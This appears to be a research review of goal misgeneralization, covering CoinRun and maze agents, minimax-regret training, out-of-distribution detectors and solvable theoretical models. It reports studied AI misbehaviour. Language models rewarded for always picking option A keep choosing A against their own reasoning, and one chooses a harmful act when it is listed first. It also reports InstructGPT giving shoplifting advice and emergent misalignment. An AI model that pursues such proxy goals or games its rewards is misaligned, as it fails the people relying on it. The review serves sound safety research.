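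Langosco and colleagues' formal test for goal-directed behaviour compares two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the agent is heading for some goal, with all possible goals equally likely beforehand; in the second, it follows a fixed table of reactions to whatever is in front of it. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if the path is more probable under the first explanation. They tried the test on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. Paths that led directly to the goal's old position had a log-probability of about −14 under the first explanation and −30 under the second, so the test classified them as goal-directed with near certainty. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route had log-probabilities of −72 and −69, which gave a 7% probability that they were goal-directed. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

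*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that covers any learning system, whether or not it represents a goal internally. The definition adds the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which roughly means that a little tuning would get the system to do it. If an agent skilfully pursues the wrong object but could not have reached the right one, Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would count it as a failure of capability.

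Both definitions rely on terms that are not yet settled. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define low reward. Shah and colleagues call their own definition of capability provisional.

In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the system scores badly on it in a new setting. This differs from the problem of a faulty reward, where a system can score highly while doing something its designers did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls the faulty-reward problem goal misspecification.

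Shah and colleagues illustrate how goal misgeneralization differs from incompetence with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully, kept collecting penalties it could observe, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

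### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the goals of moving right and getting the coin required the same behaviour. When the coin was placed randomly in tests, the agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

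An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels in *CoinRun* (2023). Their agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A simple script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 56%, and the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own replication, the agent's average reward hardly changed. Both results suggest that these agents collected most of their coins by accident. The agents in the original experiment did better than an estimate for agents that could not see the coin, so they may not have ignored it completely.

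Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. Variety was slower to help in a maze where agents had learned to go to the top right corner for a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, and the agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

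The CoinRun agents had two components, an actor that chose actions and a critic that predicted future reward and guided the actor's learning. The two learned different proxies. The critic's predictions were highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. An actor with the critic's proxy would have stayed at the wall, but this actor went through it all 114 times it got there, because it had learned to move right. So even a critic that predicts reward correctly may not be enough to give the actor the right goal.

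Shah and colleagues also give an example without reinforcement learning. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of asking a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluating an expression. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6 before answering, even though its instructions were to answer once all values were known. This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering. It counts as a goal only because the definition concerns behaviour, and a reader could equally call it a habit copied from the examples.

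### When average reward permits a proxy

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out conditions under which training permits a proxy goal. They treat an environment as a collection of levels, such as mazes with different layouts. A policy's return in a level is its expected total reward there, with later rewards counting for less. The theorem below assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1.

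A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a constant C. In CoinRun, a level with the coin at the far end is non-distinguishing. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

Ordinary training is meant to maximise average return over the training levels, but it rarely reaches the exact maximum. Let ε be the optimisation slack, meaning that training may produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the maximum. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls short of the best true return there by more than βC.

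A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, even at the expense of the true goal where the two conflict, loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. If α and ε are both 0.01, C is 0.5 and every deployment level is distinguishing, the policy loses an average of at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment.

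Raising the proportion of distinguishing levels, α, to ε/C (2% in the example) rules this policy out, because its average training loss is greater than αC and so it is no longer within ε of the maximum. A policy that fails in only some distinguishing levels could still be within ε. If α is zero, as in the original CoinRun training, even perfect optimisation does not rule out the proxy.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result and applies it to systems that answer questions. Suppose a model learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the labels fit two goals equally well: predicting whether the code is correct, and predicting what the engineer would say. The two goals give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. A training method that may return any policy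 that is optimal on the training data could therefore return one with the wrong goal.

Both results show only that misgeneralization is possible. The policies within ε of the maximum always include some that pursue the true goal, and the first theorem gives no probability for these or for the ones that misgeneralize. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they leave out inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others.

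### Training where regret is highest

Training for minimax regret instead excludes the proxy. A policy's regret in a level is the best achievable return minus the policy's return. Minimax-regret training seeks the policy with the lowest regret when an adversary chooses the levels. According to the second theorem, any policy within ε of this optimum is also within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there.

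The proof depends on the policy being able to observe which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every mix of levels the adversary could choose, including the mix in deployment. In practice, if an agent ignores cheese outside the corner of a maze, the adversary can keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to look for it.

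An adversary that only sought low returns would not have the same effect, because it could choose unsolvable mazes, where every policy earns nothing and the agent has nothing to learn. Regret in these mazes is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret would avoid them. The guarantee still requires that the adversary can find or create distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them.

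Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Chests were plentiful in most training levels, but keys were plentiful at test time. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels led to the wrong goal until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10% in the first and third worlds and about 1% in the second. The theorem does not predict these thresholds, because nobody knows ε for the trained networks.

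They compared this with two adversarial methods. One stores levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and trains the agent on them again. The other, ACCEL, also edits those levels to make similar ones. With the cheese in the corner, the agent learned the right goal with both methods when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, and some versions succeeded with fewer.

The methods also failed in several cases, mostly for one of two reasons:

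- **The adversary may not find the right levels.** Each method that relied on a practical estimate of regret had a share α below which it failed. If distinguishing levels never occur, replaying old levels cannot help. ACCEL could still succeed at α = 0, but only with edits that could create distinguishing levels.
- **The estimate of regret may be wrong.** The practical estimate treats the highest return seen so far in a level as the best possible one. When chests are rare, the agent seldom earns a high return by chance, so its regret looks smaller than it is. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the world of keys and chests.

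When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal in all three worlds at every positive α they tested, down to 0.001%. That calculation uses an algorithm that solves each maze, and most real tasks have no equivalent algorithm.

### Why detectors missed the moved coin

If no training level reveals the proxy, an agent might still detect in deployment that something has changed. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. Whenever a warning signal crossed a threshold, an expert agent trained with randomly placed coins chose the next action. Five of the signals measured the original agent's uncertainty about what to do. Two others came from applying Deep-SVDD, an established anomaly detector, to either the game images or the agent's internal representation of them.

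Any help was better than none. But for the same amount of help, asking based on uncertainty signals did significantly worse than asking at random moments, and asking based on anomaly detectors did about as well as random. The agent that used uncertainty signals mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained helpers on the shifted levels themselves. These did far better than asking at random. A helper given the images asked for help 11% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One given only the agent's internal representation asked 6% of the time with the coin present and 13% with it absent, and tended to ask near ledges instead. The researchers infer that the agent's network does not represent the coin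 at all. The evidence is indirect and comes from one game, but this would explain the result, since a detector that reads the network's internal state cannot detect a change in something the network has discarded. The change is also hard to detect from the raw image, because the coin takes up very few pixels.

Out-of-distribution detectors have been somewhat useful for language models. MATS, an AI safety research programme, describes a study of guard models, which flag unsafe conversations. Adding two detectors to a guard model raised the share of failures it caught from 39% to 45%. This was a larger gain than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters, but the guard model and detectors together still missed more than half of the failures.

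### Which goal does training select?

A few experiments have examined which feature an agent generalises by, a question the possibility theorems leave open. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour more than by shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Evidently either feature can dominate, depending on the task and the agent.

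Brown and Young trained 108 agents on one goal or on two in succession, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In 90% of the pairs held back for testing, one score per object correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as their colour, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. A small model of how a few such values change during training predicted the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training it had not been fitted to.

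Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simpler case mathematically. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ and average training reward rᵢ. Each weight is proportional to e^(ηᵢ), and training adjusts the numbers ηᵢ by gradient ascent on the average reward J = ∑ᵢ wᵢrᵢ. This gives

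dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − J).

The weight on any policy that earns less than the maximum reward eventually shrinks toward zero. If two policies both earn the maximum, the one with more weight grows faster, so its lead widens. Suppose a proxy policy and the intended policy both earn the maximum and start with 20% and 10% of the weight, while a useless policy that earns nothing starts with 70%. By the time the useless policy has shrunk to 1%, the equations give the proxy about 92% and the intended policy about 7%. The proxy ends up with most of the weight only because it started with more than the intended policy. Real training also changes the policies themselves, which this model leaves out.

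### Evidence from language models

In a deployed language model, it can be hard to tell whether the training feedback was correct. Shah and colleagues suggested InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as a possible case of goal misgeneralization because it gave detailed advice on shoplifting despite training meant to make it harmless. But OpenAI had told the people rating the model's answers to put helpfulness first, so the feedback may have rewarded such advice.

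A similar doubt applies to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups it with goal misgeneralization as a kind of unintended generalisation. However, some of the datasets that cause it consist of harmful advice, so the training signal itself was incorrect.

Controlled experiments can avoid this problem. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob" with about equal probability. Alice answered questions marked A correctly and refused those marked B, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions marked A then made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions marked A and fell from 40% to zero on those marked B. The questions were identical apart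 from the mark, and the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Because the researchers had built both policies into the model, the experiment shows that training can select a policy that fails elsewhere, but it doesn't show how often this happens naturally.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) describe a proxy that emerged during training. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded language models for choosing the correct option, which was always option A. Every reward was correct, but always choosing A earned as much as solving the problem. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to chance. The larger Qwen2.5 models still solved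 most problems after the same training. Because no training question distinguished the two goals, training permitted the proxy in every model but did not always select it.

Some models worked out the right answer but still chose A. The table shows how often the reasoning supported the correct answer while the chosen option was wrong. Another language model judged the reasoning to produce the first two columns of figures, and a simple check for the right number produced the last.

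| Model | Judge, options shuffled in training | Judge, answer always A | Number check, answer always A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 16% |

The two measures disagree widely for Qwen2.5-3B, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Where the effect occurs, it meets Shah and colleagues' extra condition, because the model can still do the intended task. Where the reasoning also fails, the model may simply have become worse at mathematics.

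The preference for A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, logic and other topics, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training with shuffled options. One prompt offered a choice between a harmful act and honest work, and the model chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with the options shuffled. Some recovered almost completely, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A for about 84% of the questions on other subjects.

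## How close do solvable models come to goal misgeneralization?

A classification problem becomes an environment of the kind Abdel Sadek and colleagues study if we treat each input as a one-move level. The agent sees the input, names a label, and earns 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the core feature has no noise, the parts of the two settings match as follows.

| Goal misgeneralization | Spurious-feature model |
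|---|---|
| Intended goal | Name the label that the core feature indicates |
| Proxy goal | Name the label that the spurious feature indicates |
| Non-distinguishing level | Majority example |
| Distinguishing level | Minority example |
| Share of distinguishing levels in training, α | Minority fraction, p |
| Share of distinguishing levels in deployment, β | 1 − p, if the correlation is reversed |
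| Optimisation slack, ε | The student's error rate in training |
| Capability | No separate counterpart |

A student that uses only the spurious feature is wrong on exactly the minority examples, so its error rate in training is p. It is within ε of the perfect rule whenever p is at most ε, which is the condition in the possibility theorem with p in place of α. The theorem applies directly to the one-move environment. At p = 0.05, the student is wrong on 5% of examples in training and 95% when the correlation is reversed.

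### Which permitted solution training picks

The theorem shows that training may return the proxy policy, but not whether it will. Langosco and colleagues expect the outcome to depend mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training method. They predict that agents will tend to learn proxies that use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

Solvable models replace this expectation with a calculation. In the earlier example with a small, noise-free core feature and p = 0.05, the theorem allows both the core and the spurious solution if ε is 0.05. The exact solution shows that the size of the ridge penalty determines whether the student classifies the minority correctly. The linear model of Jain and colleagues also gives the number of examples after which each feature dominates.

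In these models we can also calculate the slack, which is an assumption in the theorem. In the main example of Jain and colleagues, the student still gets 9% of examples wrong when its loss is close to the minimum, mostly because of the squared loss and not because training stopped too early. An agent can therefore stay within the theorem's slack even when its optimiser works almost perfectly.

However, each answer applies to only one student and one data distribution. Nobody knows how to measure the strengths of the "coin" and "right-hand wall" features in a game-playing network before training it, so the formulas don't yet predict which goal such a network will learn.

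### Why the core feature should have no noise

In the introduction's two-feature problem, the core feature was noisy, so using the shortcut raised accuracy in training. A student that relied on the shortcut had learned the right rule for the training distribution.

In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that always goes to the coin already performs optimally in training, so the puzzle is why training selects a different goal. A solvable model reproduces this situation only if its core feature is noise-free. The small-core example and the exclusive-or problem both meet this condition, so they are better analogues than the introduction's example.

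The noisy version is like a game in which the agent cannot see the coin clearly and sensibly heads for where coins usually are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat such partly observed environments separately, because no policy can reach zero regret in every level of them. In the two-feature problem, the classifier with the best worst-group accuracy uses only the core feature and is still wrong 16% of the time.

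### Is a confident shortcut a form of competence?

A classifier that follows the wrong feature can be consistent, confident and almost always wrong after the shift. Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on how the term is defined.

A classifier that learns to name the colour's label instead of the true one meets the formal criterion for goal misgeneralization used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which requires only that the policy be optimal for the proxy in deployment and fall well short on the true goal. They nevertheless distinguish their subject from shortcut learning in classifiers by its emphasis on "shortcut *reward functions*, rather than shortcut policies". Shortcut reward functions and shortcut policies are hard to tell apart when the model makes only one move, because the goal "name the colour's label" has one best policy, which is to name the colour's label. In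 a maze, the goal of reaching the corner calls for a different route in every layout.

The result of Langosco and colleagues' test depends on which goals one allows. Suppose a classifier follows colour on ten images where colour and shape disagree. If any labelling of the ten images could be the agent's goal, and any labelling could also be a fixed table of reactions, the observed answers have a probability of 1 in 1,024 under each explanation. The test requires the goal explanation to be more probable, so the classifier fails. If the only possible goals are "follow colour" and "follow shape", the probability under the goal explanation rises to 1 in 2, and the classifier passes easily. Langosco and colleagues say that capability and goal failures are difficult to separate in supervised learning. They say that in reinforcement learning, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the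 environment works, and the goal to understanding the reward.

The tuning criterion of Shah and colleagues gives different answers for different solvable students:

- The linear student of Jain and colleagues fails the test early in training, when it has barely begun to align with the teacher. It plausibly passes after 20d examples, when it is closely aligned but still misclassifies nearly all of the minority.
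- The exclusive-or network in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem fails, because it has hardly begun to learn the core rule.
- A network that has learned both features but relies on the spurious one passes if retraining its last layer is enough to correct it.

Shah and colleagues also chose examples in which the system scored almost perfectly on some non-trivial task. Naming a digit's colour hardly counts as non-trivial, but recognising a forest behind a bird might. Mishra and colleagues already use "goal misgeneralization" more broadly, applying it to language models that always choose option A, a very simple proxy.

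### What a classifier leaves out

A supervised student receives the right answer even when its own was wrong, whereas a reinforcement learning agent receives a reward only for the action it took. An agent that never tries the intended goal in a level that distinguishes that goal from the shortcut therefore gets no evidence that the goal would have yielded a higher reward. The model at the end of this section shows that this difference can change how long a learner relies on a shortcut.

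A classifier also has no skills that it could misuse, and the worst a binary classifier can do is get every label wrong. The CoinRun agent can still jump and dodge after the shift, and it uses these skills to go past the coin. Langosco and colleagues argue that such an agent may do more harm than an incompetent one, because it can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

Solvable models of spurious features also fix the test distribution in advance, whereas an agent can cause the shift itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world to chop trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth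 rate to zero, the agent drove the trees to extinction. The agent's own competence, not an outside change, revealed the difference between chopping fast and chopping sustainably.

None of these classifiers has an internal goal, a representation of an outcome that the system plans to bring about. This is a less serious shortcoming than it may seem, because none of the published definitions of goal misgeneralization requires one.

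### The RL perceptron

A solvable model can include reward and several decisions. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extends the teacher-student setup to policy learning. The student makes T binary decisions in an episode. For each decision, it sees a new random input x and chooses the sign of w·x. The correct choice is the sign of w\*·x. The student gets no feedback on individual choices. In the basic version, it receives a reward at the end of the episode only if all T choices were correct.

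After a rewarded episode, the student adjusts its weights to make the choices it just made more likely. This rule is a simplified form of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that strengthens actions in proportion to the reward that follows them. Simulations with the exact REINFORCE algorithm behaved qualitatively the same way.

The order parameters are again Q and R. Let P = 1 − arccos(R/√Q)/π be the probability that one decision is correct, η the learning rate multiplied by the size of the reward, and t the number of episodes divided by d. In high dimension,

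dR/dt = (η/√(2π)) · (1 + R/√Q) · P^(T−1)

dQ/dt = η√(2Q/π) · (1 + R/√Q) · P^(T−1) + η²P^T/T.

The factor P^(T−1) is the probability that the other T − 1 decisions are also correct. With T = 12, it is 1/2,048 for a student that guesses and 0.31 for one that is right 90% of the time. Learning therefore starts with a long plateau, followed by a rapid rise. A supervised student of the same form has no such plateau.

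A penalty for failed episodes shortens the plateau, because the student also learns from its failures. But if the penalty is too large, the equations have a second stable solution with a lower overlap. With T = 13 and a penalty in a certain range, a student that starts at random usually ends up in this worse solution.

Relaxing the condition for reward has a similar drawback. If the student needs only n of its T decisions to be correct, it learns faster at first but ends up less accurate, because the reward also strengthens some wrong decisions. Patel and colleagues found this trade-off in the video game Bossfight, where agents trained with one life learned more slowly than agents trained with four but eventually did better. In Pong, agents that had to survive longer to earn a reward also learned more slowly, and some of them later overtook the others, but training ended before the final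 accuracies were clear.

The model has no proxy goal, because it has only one teacher and every input feature that predicts the reward is part of the rule. A student in the worse solution performs the same task less well. The student's choices also don't affect the inputs it receives next.

### Other candidates for the closest approach

Later solvable models supply several of the missing parts. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) gives the agent several skills, each with its own teacher, and a set of context weights that determine how the skills combine. The paper's equations imply that an agent with perfect skills still gets a third of its decisions wrong if the cosine between its context weights and the correct ones is 0.5. It would get every decision right in only 4% of eight-decision episodes. In the paper's calculations, learning the skills takes most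 of the training time and learning to combine them is comparatively quick, which resembles Shah and colleagues' criterion for capability. However, only one combination reliably earns the reward, so nothing in training makes the agent prefer a wrong one.

In *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) model an agent that moves through space by taking a sequence of actions. The agent tends to learn to reach the target before it learns an efficient path. It must choose all its movements at the start of the episode, and there is only one target.

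An agent can also settle on the wrong outcome without a misleading cue. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, solve the average dynamics of REINFORCE for an agent that has to hit a small target and is penalized for effort. Without the penalty, and when the agent has to learn only its average action, starting six target-widths away instead of four multiplies the learning time by several thousand. With the penalty, the agent may "quit" and do almost nothing. Quitting only resembles pursuing a wrong goal, because saving effort is part of the true reward and a quitting agent has not learned to hit the target. *A Study of Policy Gradient on a Class of Exactly Solvable Models* (2020) calculates the probability that training ends at each of several local optima, and a theory of goal selection would need results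 of this kind.

*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's effect on its own data. The agent chooses between two branches and must then represent three features in two dimensions. In the safe-looking branch, features 1 and 2 never occur together, so the best representation for that branch lets them overlap. They do occur together in the other branch, where the overlap causes errors. With this representation, the first branch returns 0 and the second −0.5 in one example, so the agent keeps avoiding the second branch. It would have earned 0.5 if it had chosen that branch and adapted its representation. The agent pursues the right reward throughout, so this is a failure of capability.

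Two models include both a reward and a proxy. One is the mixture of fixed policies that Barzdukas and colleagues analyse. Suppose the proxy fails in a fraction α of training episodes, and the intended policy starts with 7% of the weight and the proxy policy with the rest. Their equations then imply that the intended policy overtakes the proxy policy after a time of about 9/α. But because the policies are fixed, the model cannot explain how training creates a proxy or why the proxy policy starts with more weight.

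Brown and Young come closer to explaining which feature an agent will value. They simulate training with ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, in place of a network's 4.8 million parameters. In the simplest version of their model, where training on one feature does not affect the others, an agent that starts with no preferences divides value between a goal's features in proportion to the square of each feature's salience. If shape is twice as salient as colour, shape receives 80% of the value. This is almost a formula for goal misgeneralization, but Brown and Young get the saliences by fitting 57 settings to the behaviour of trained agents, rather than deriving them from the network or its data.

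| Model | Reward | Several actions | Skill separate from goal | Proxy or misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious-feature classifiers | No | No | No | Yes |
| RL perceptron | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vastola and Rajan | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vastola and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Barzdukas and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
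| Brown and Young | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The noise-free spurious-feature models arguably come closest to goal misgeneralization, because they derive the choice between two nearly tied solutions from the data and the training rule. Brown and Young's model is closer to the behaviour of real agents, but it describes that behaviour without deriving it. No model in the table has all four parts. An exact model that does may exist elsewhere, since the relevant work is scattered across physics, neuroscience and machine learning.

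### Why models of reward hacking are not substitutes

Theories of reward hacking also contain a true objective and a proxy, but in most of them the proxy is the reward itself. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), an agent divides limited effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation measures. Suppose there are two equally valuable qualities, each improves with the square root of effort, and the agent gives half weight to the evaluation and half to the true objective. If the evaluation measures only one quality, at its true value, the agent spends 80% of its effort there instead of 50%. The model has no learning dynamics, and its problem, unlike goal misgeneralization, would disappear if the evaluation were complete.

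*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger. The result addresses how far one can safely optimise a given proxy, but not why a system would learn that proxy.

The closest parallel is in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which analyses a linear model where the learned and true rewards agree along some directions and may differ arbitrarily along all others. If the familiar data lie along the directions of agreement, the two rewards are indistinguishable until the data change. In this model, the learned reward itself generalises wrongly, and so will a system that optimises it.

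### The smallest model that would close the gap

A small extension of the RL perceptron would have all four parts. Each episode has a target, +1 or −1, and the agent sees two signals of it at the start. The core signal is always right but faint, with size a. The cue has size 1 but points to the wrong target in a minority of episodes, a fraction p. The agent chooses a target and keeps it for T moves. At each move, the sign of w\*·x gives the direction towards target +1, and the opposite direction leads to −1, so the agent has to learn w\* to steer. It earns a reward of 1 only if all T moves lead to the true target.

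The agent's skill is P, the probability that one move leads towards the target it has chosen. Its goal depends on two other numbers. Let u be the amount that the core signal adds to the log-odds of choosing the true target, and b the amount that the cue adds in majority episodes and subtracts in minority ones. If σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and s(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), following the average reward gradient gives

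du/dt = a²G · [(1 − p)·s(u + b) + p·s(u − b)]

db/dt = G · [(1 − p)·s(u + b) − p·s(u − b)],

where G = P^T − (1 − P)^T and t is the number of episodes times the learning rate. The steering weights follow nearly the same equations as in the RL perceptron, except that almost all rewards come from episodes in which the agent has chosen the true target. An agent that always follows the cue chooses correctly in a share 1 − p of episodes, so it can learn to steer almost as fast as one with the right goal.

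An agent in this model would competently pursue the wrong target. With P = 0.99 and T = 13, an agent that relies on the cue reaches its chosen target in 88% of episodes, including those where the cue is wrong. The model would also meet Shah and colleagues' condition, because correcting the goal means changing two numbers, while learning to steer means learning d weights.

Starting from u = b = 0, the agent's choices in minority episodes get worse at first if a² is less than 1 − 2p, the same condition as in Fazla and Hashemi's spiked model, but learning then proceeds differently. In minority episodes, an agent that follows the cue with 90% confidence tries the true target only 10% of the time, so the gradient weight under reward is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.9 for a labelled minority example under cross-entropy. If the core signal has no influence yet, the majority and minority weights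 under reward are equal, so the cue's influence keeps growing for any p below one half. Under cross-entropy, the growth would stop when the influence reached log((1 − p)/p).

The table shows the time until the agent chooses the true target in more than half of minority episodes. The values are numerical solutions for a² = 0.25 and an agent that already steers perfectly.

| Minority fraction p | Trained on labels | Trained on reward |
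|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 36 | about 160 |
| 0.01 | about 560 | about 18,000 |

The model therefore predicts that shortcuts last longer in agents trained on reward than in classifiers trained on the same signals, and that the difference grows as distinguishing episodes become rarer. Methods that make the agent explore should reduce this difference. The episode length T enters both goal equations only through the common factor G, so longer episodes should delay the choice of goal without changing the path that u and b follow.

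Both predictions could fail in real agents. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues largely recovered when only 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, so the coin may be a stronger signal than a² = 0.25 implies, or training may have kept the agents exploring. To test the predictions directly, one could train two copies of the same network on the same levels, one on labels for the correct target and the other on reward, and compare how quickly each recovers as p changes.

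The sketch still leaves out shifts that the agent causes, because the agent's moves do not affect later inputs. It also supplies the two candidate goals as ready-made features, whereas a deep network has to learn its own. Adding agent-caused shifts or feature learning would make the equations much harder to solve, but the published definitions of goal misgeneralization require neither.

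## Why are these models seldom presented as alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The Teacher-Mixture model is relevant because it shows how a student can learn a rule other than the one its designers wanted. However, the papers that introduced and extended the model present it as work on unfair classifiers.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues open their paper with the marginalisation of social groups and use drug trials as their running example. About half of their 59 references concern fairness or discrimination, from US guidance on hiring to books such as *Algorithms of Oppression*. Most of the others concern class imbalance, statistical physics, datasets and software. They cite no alignment research. The closest reference is a 2021 survey of ethical and social harms from language models.

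Jain and colleagues apply the model to fairness and robustness, and group earlier work under three headings: class imbalance and fairness, simplicity bias, and spurious correlations. They cite no alignment research among their 43 references. The closest are a review of shortcut learning and a paper on invariant risk minimisation, a training method for finding features whose relation to the label stays the same in every environment.

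These two papers have an author in common, so the counts do not describe the field. Other solvable-model papers use similar terms in their titles, such as "covariate shift" (Tripuraneni and colleagues) and "spurious correlations" (Bombari and Mondelli), but a title does not show what a paper cites. Searching for the word "alignment" would not help much, because the word already has a geometric meaning in this literature. When Jain and colleagues write that a student aligns with its teacher, they mean that the angle between two weight vectors is small.

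### An older vocabulary

Researchers had named these problems long before anyone demonstrated goal misgeneralization. Jain and colleagues cite a 1993 paper on training neural networks with imbalanced classes, and the 80% threshold that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues use dates from the 1970s. Sagawa, Canatar, Tripuraneni and their colleagues published papers on spurious features and covariate shift before Langosco and colleagues' 2022 experiments. A theorist writing about bias at that time could use established datasets, measures and corrections, while experiments on goal misgeneralization were only beginning to appear.

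Timing is only part of the explanation. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports that alignment researchers were writing about distribution shift by 2016, so there was alignment work to cite. Jain and colleagues published their paper two years after the first experiments on goal misgeneralization. They may have kept the terminology of the model they were extending.

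### Classifiers, physicists and funders

A second possible reason is that most solvable models describe classifiers, while alignment researchers often write about the goals of agents. Simon and colleagues divide the study of deep learning into three levels. They compare their own subject, the mechanics of training, to physics. They compare mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network, to biology. They assign a model's goals to the third level, psychology, which is furthest from their own. A theorist who accepts this division has a reason to leave the study of goals to other researchers.

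Theorists who model an agent do not necessarily connect their work to alignment. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, by Lee and colleagues, analyses a solvable model of reinforcement learning in which the agent has several skills. As the title suggests, the same mathematics would also naturally interest researchers who study animal learning.

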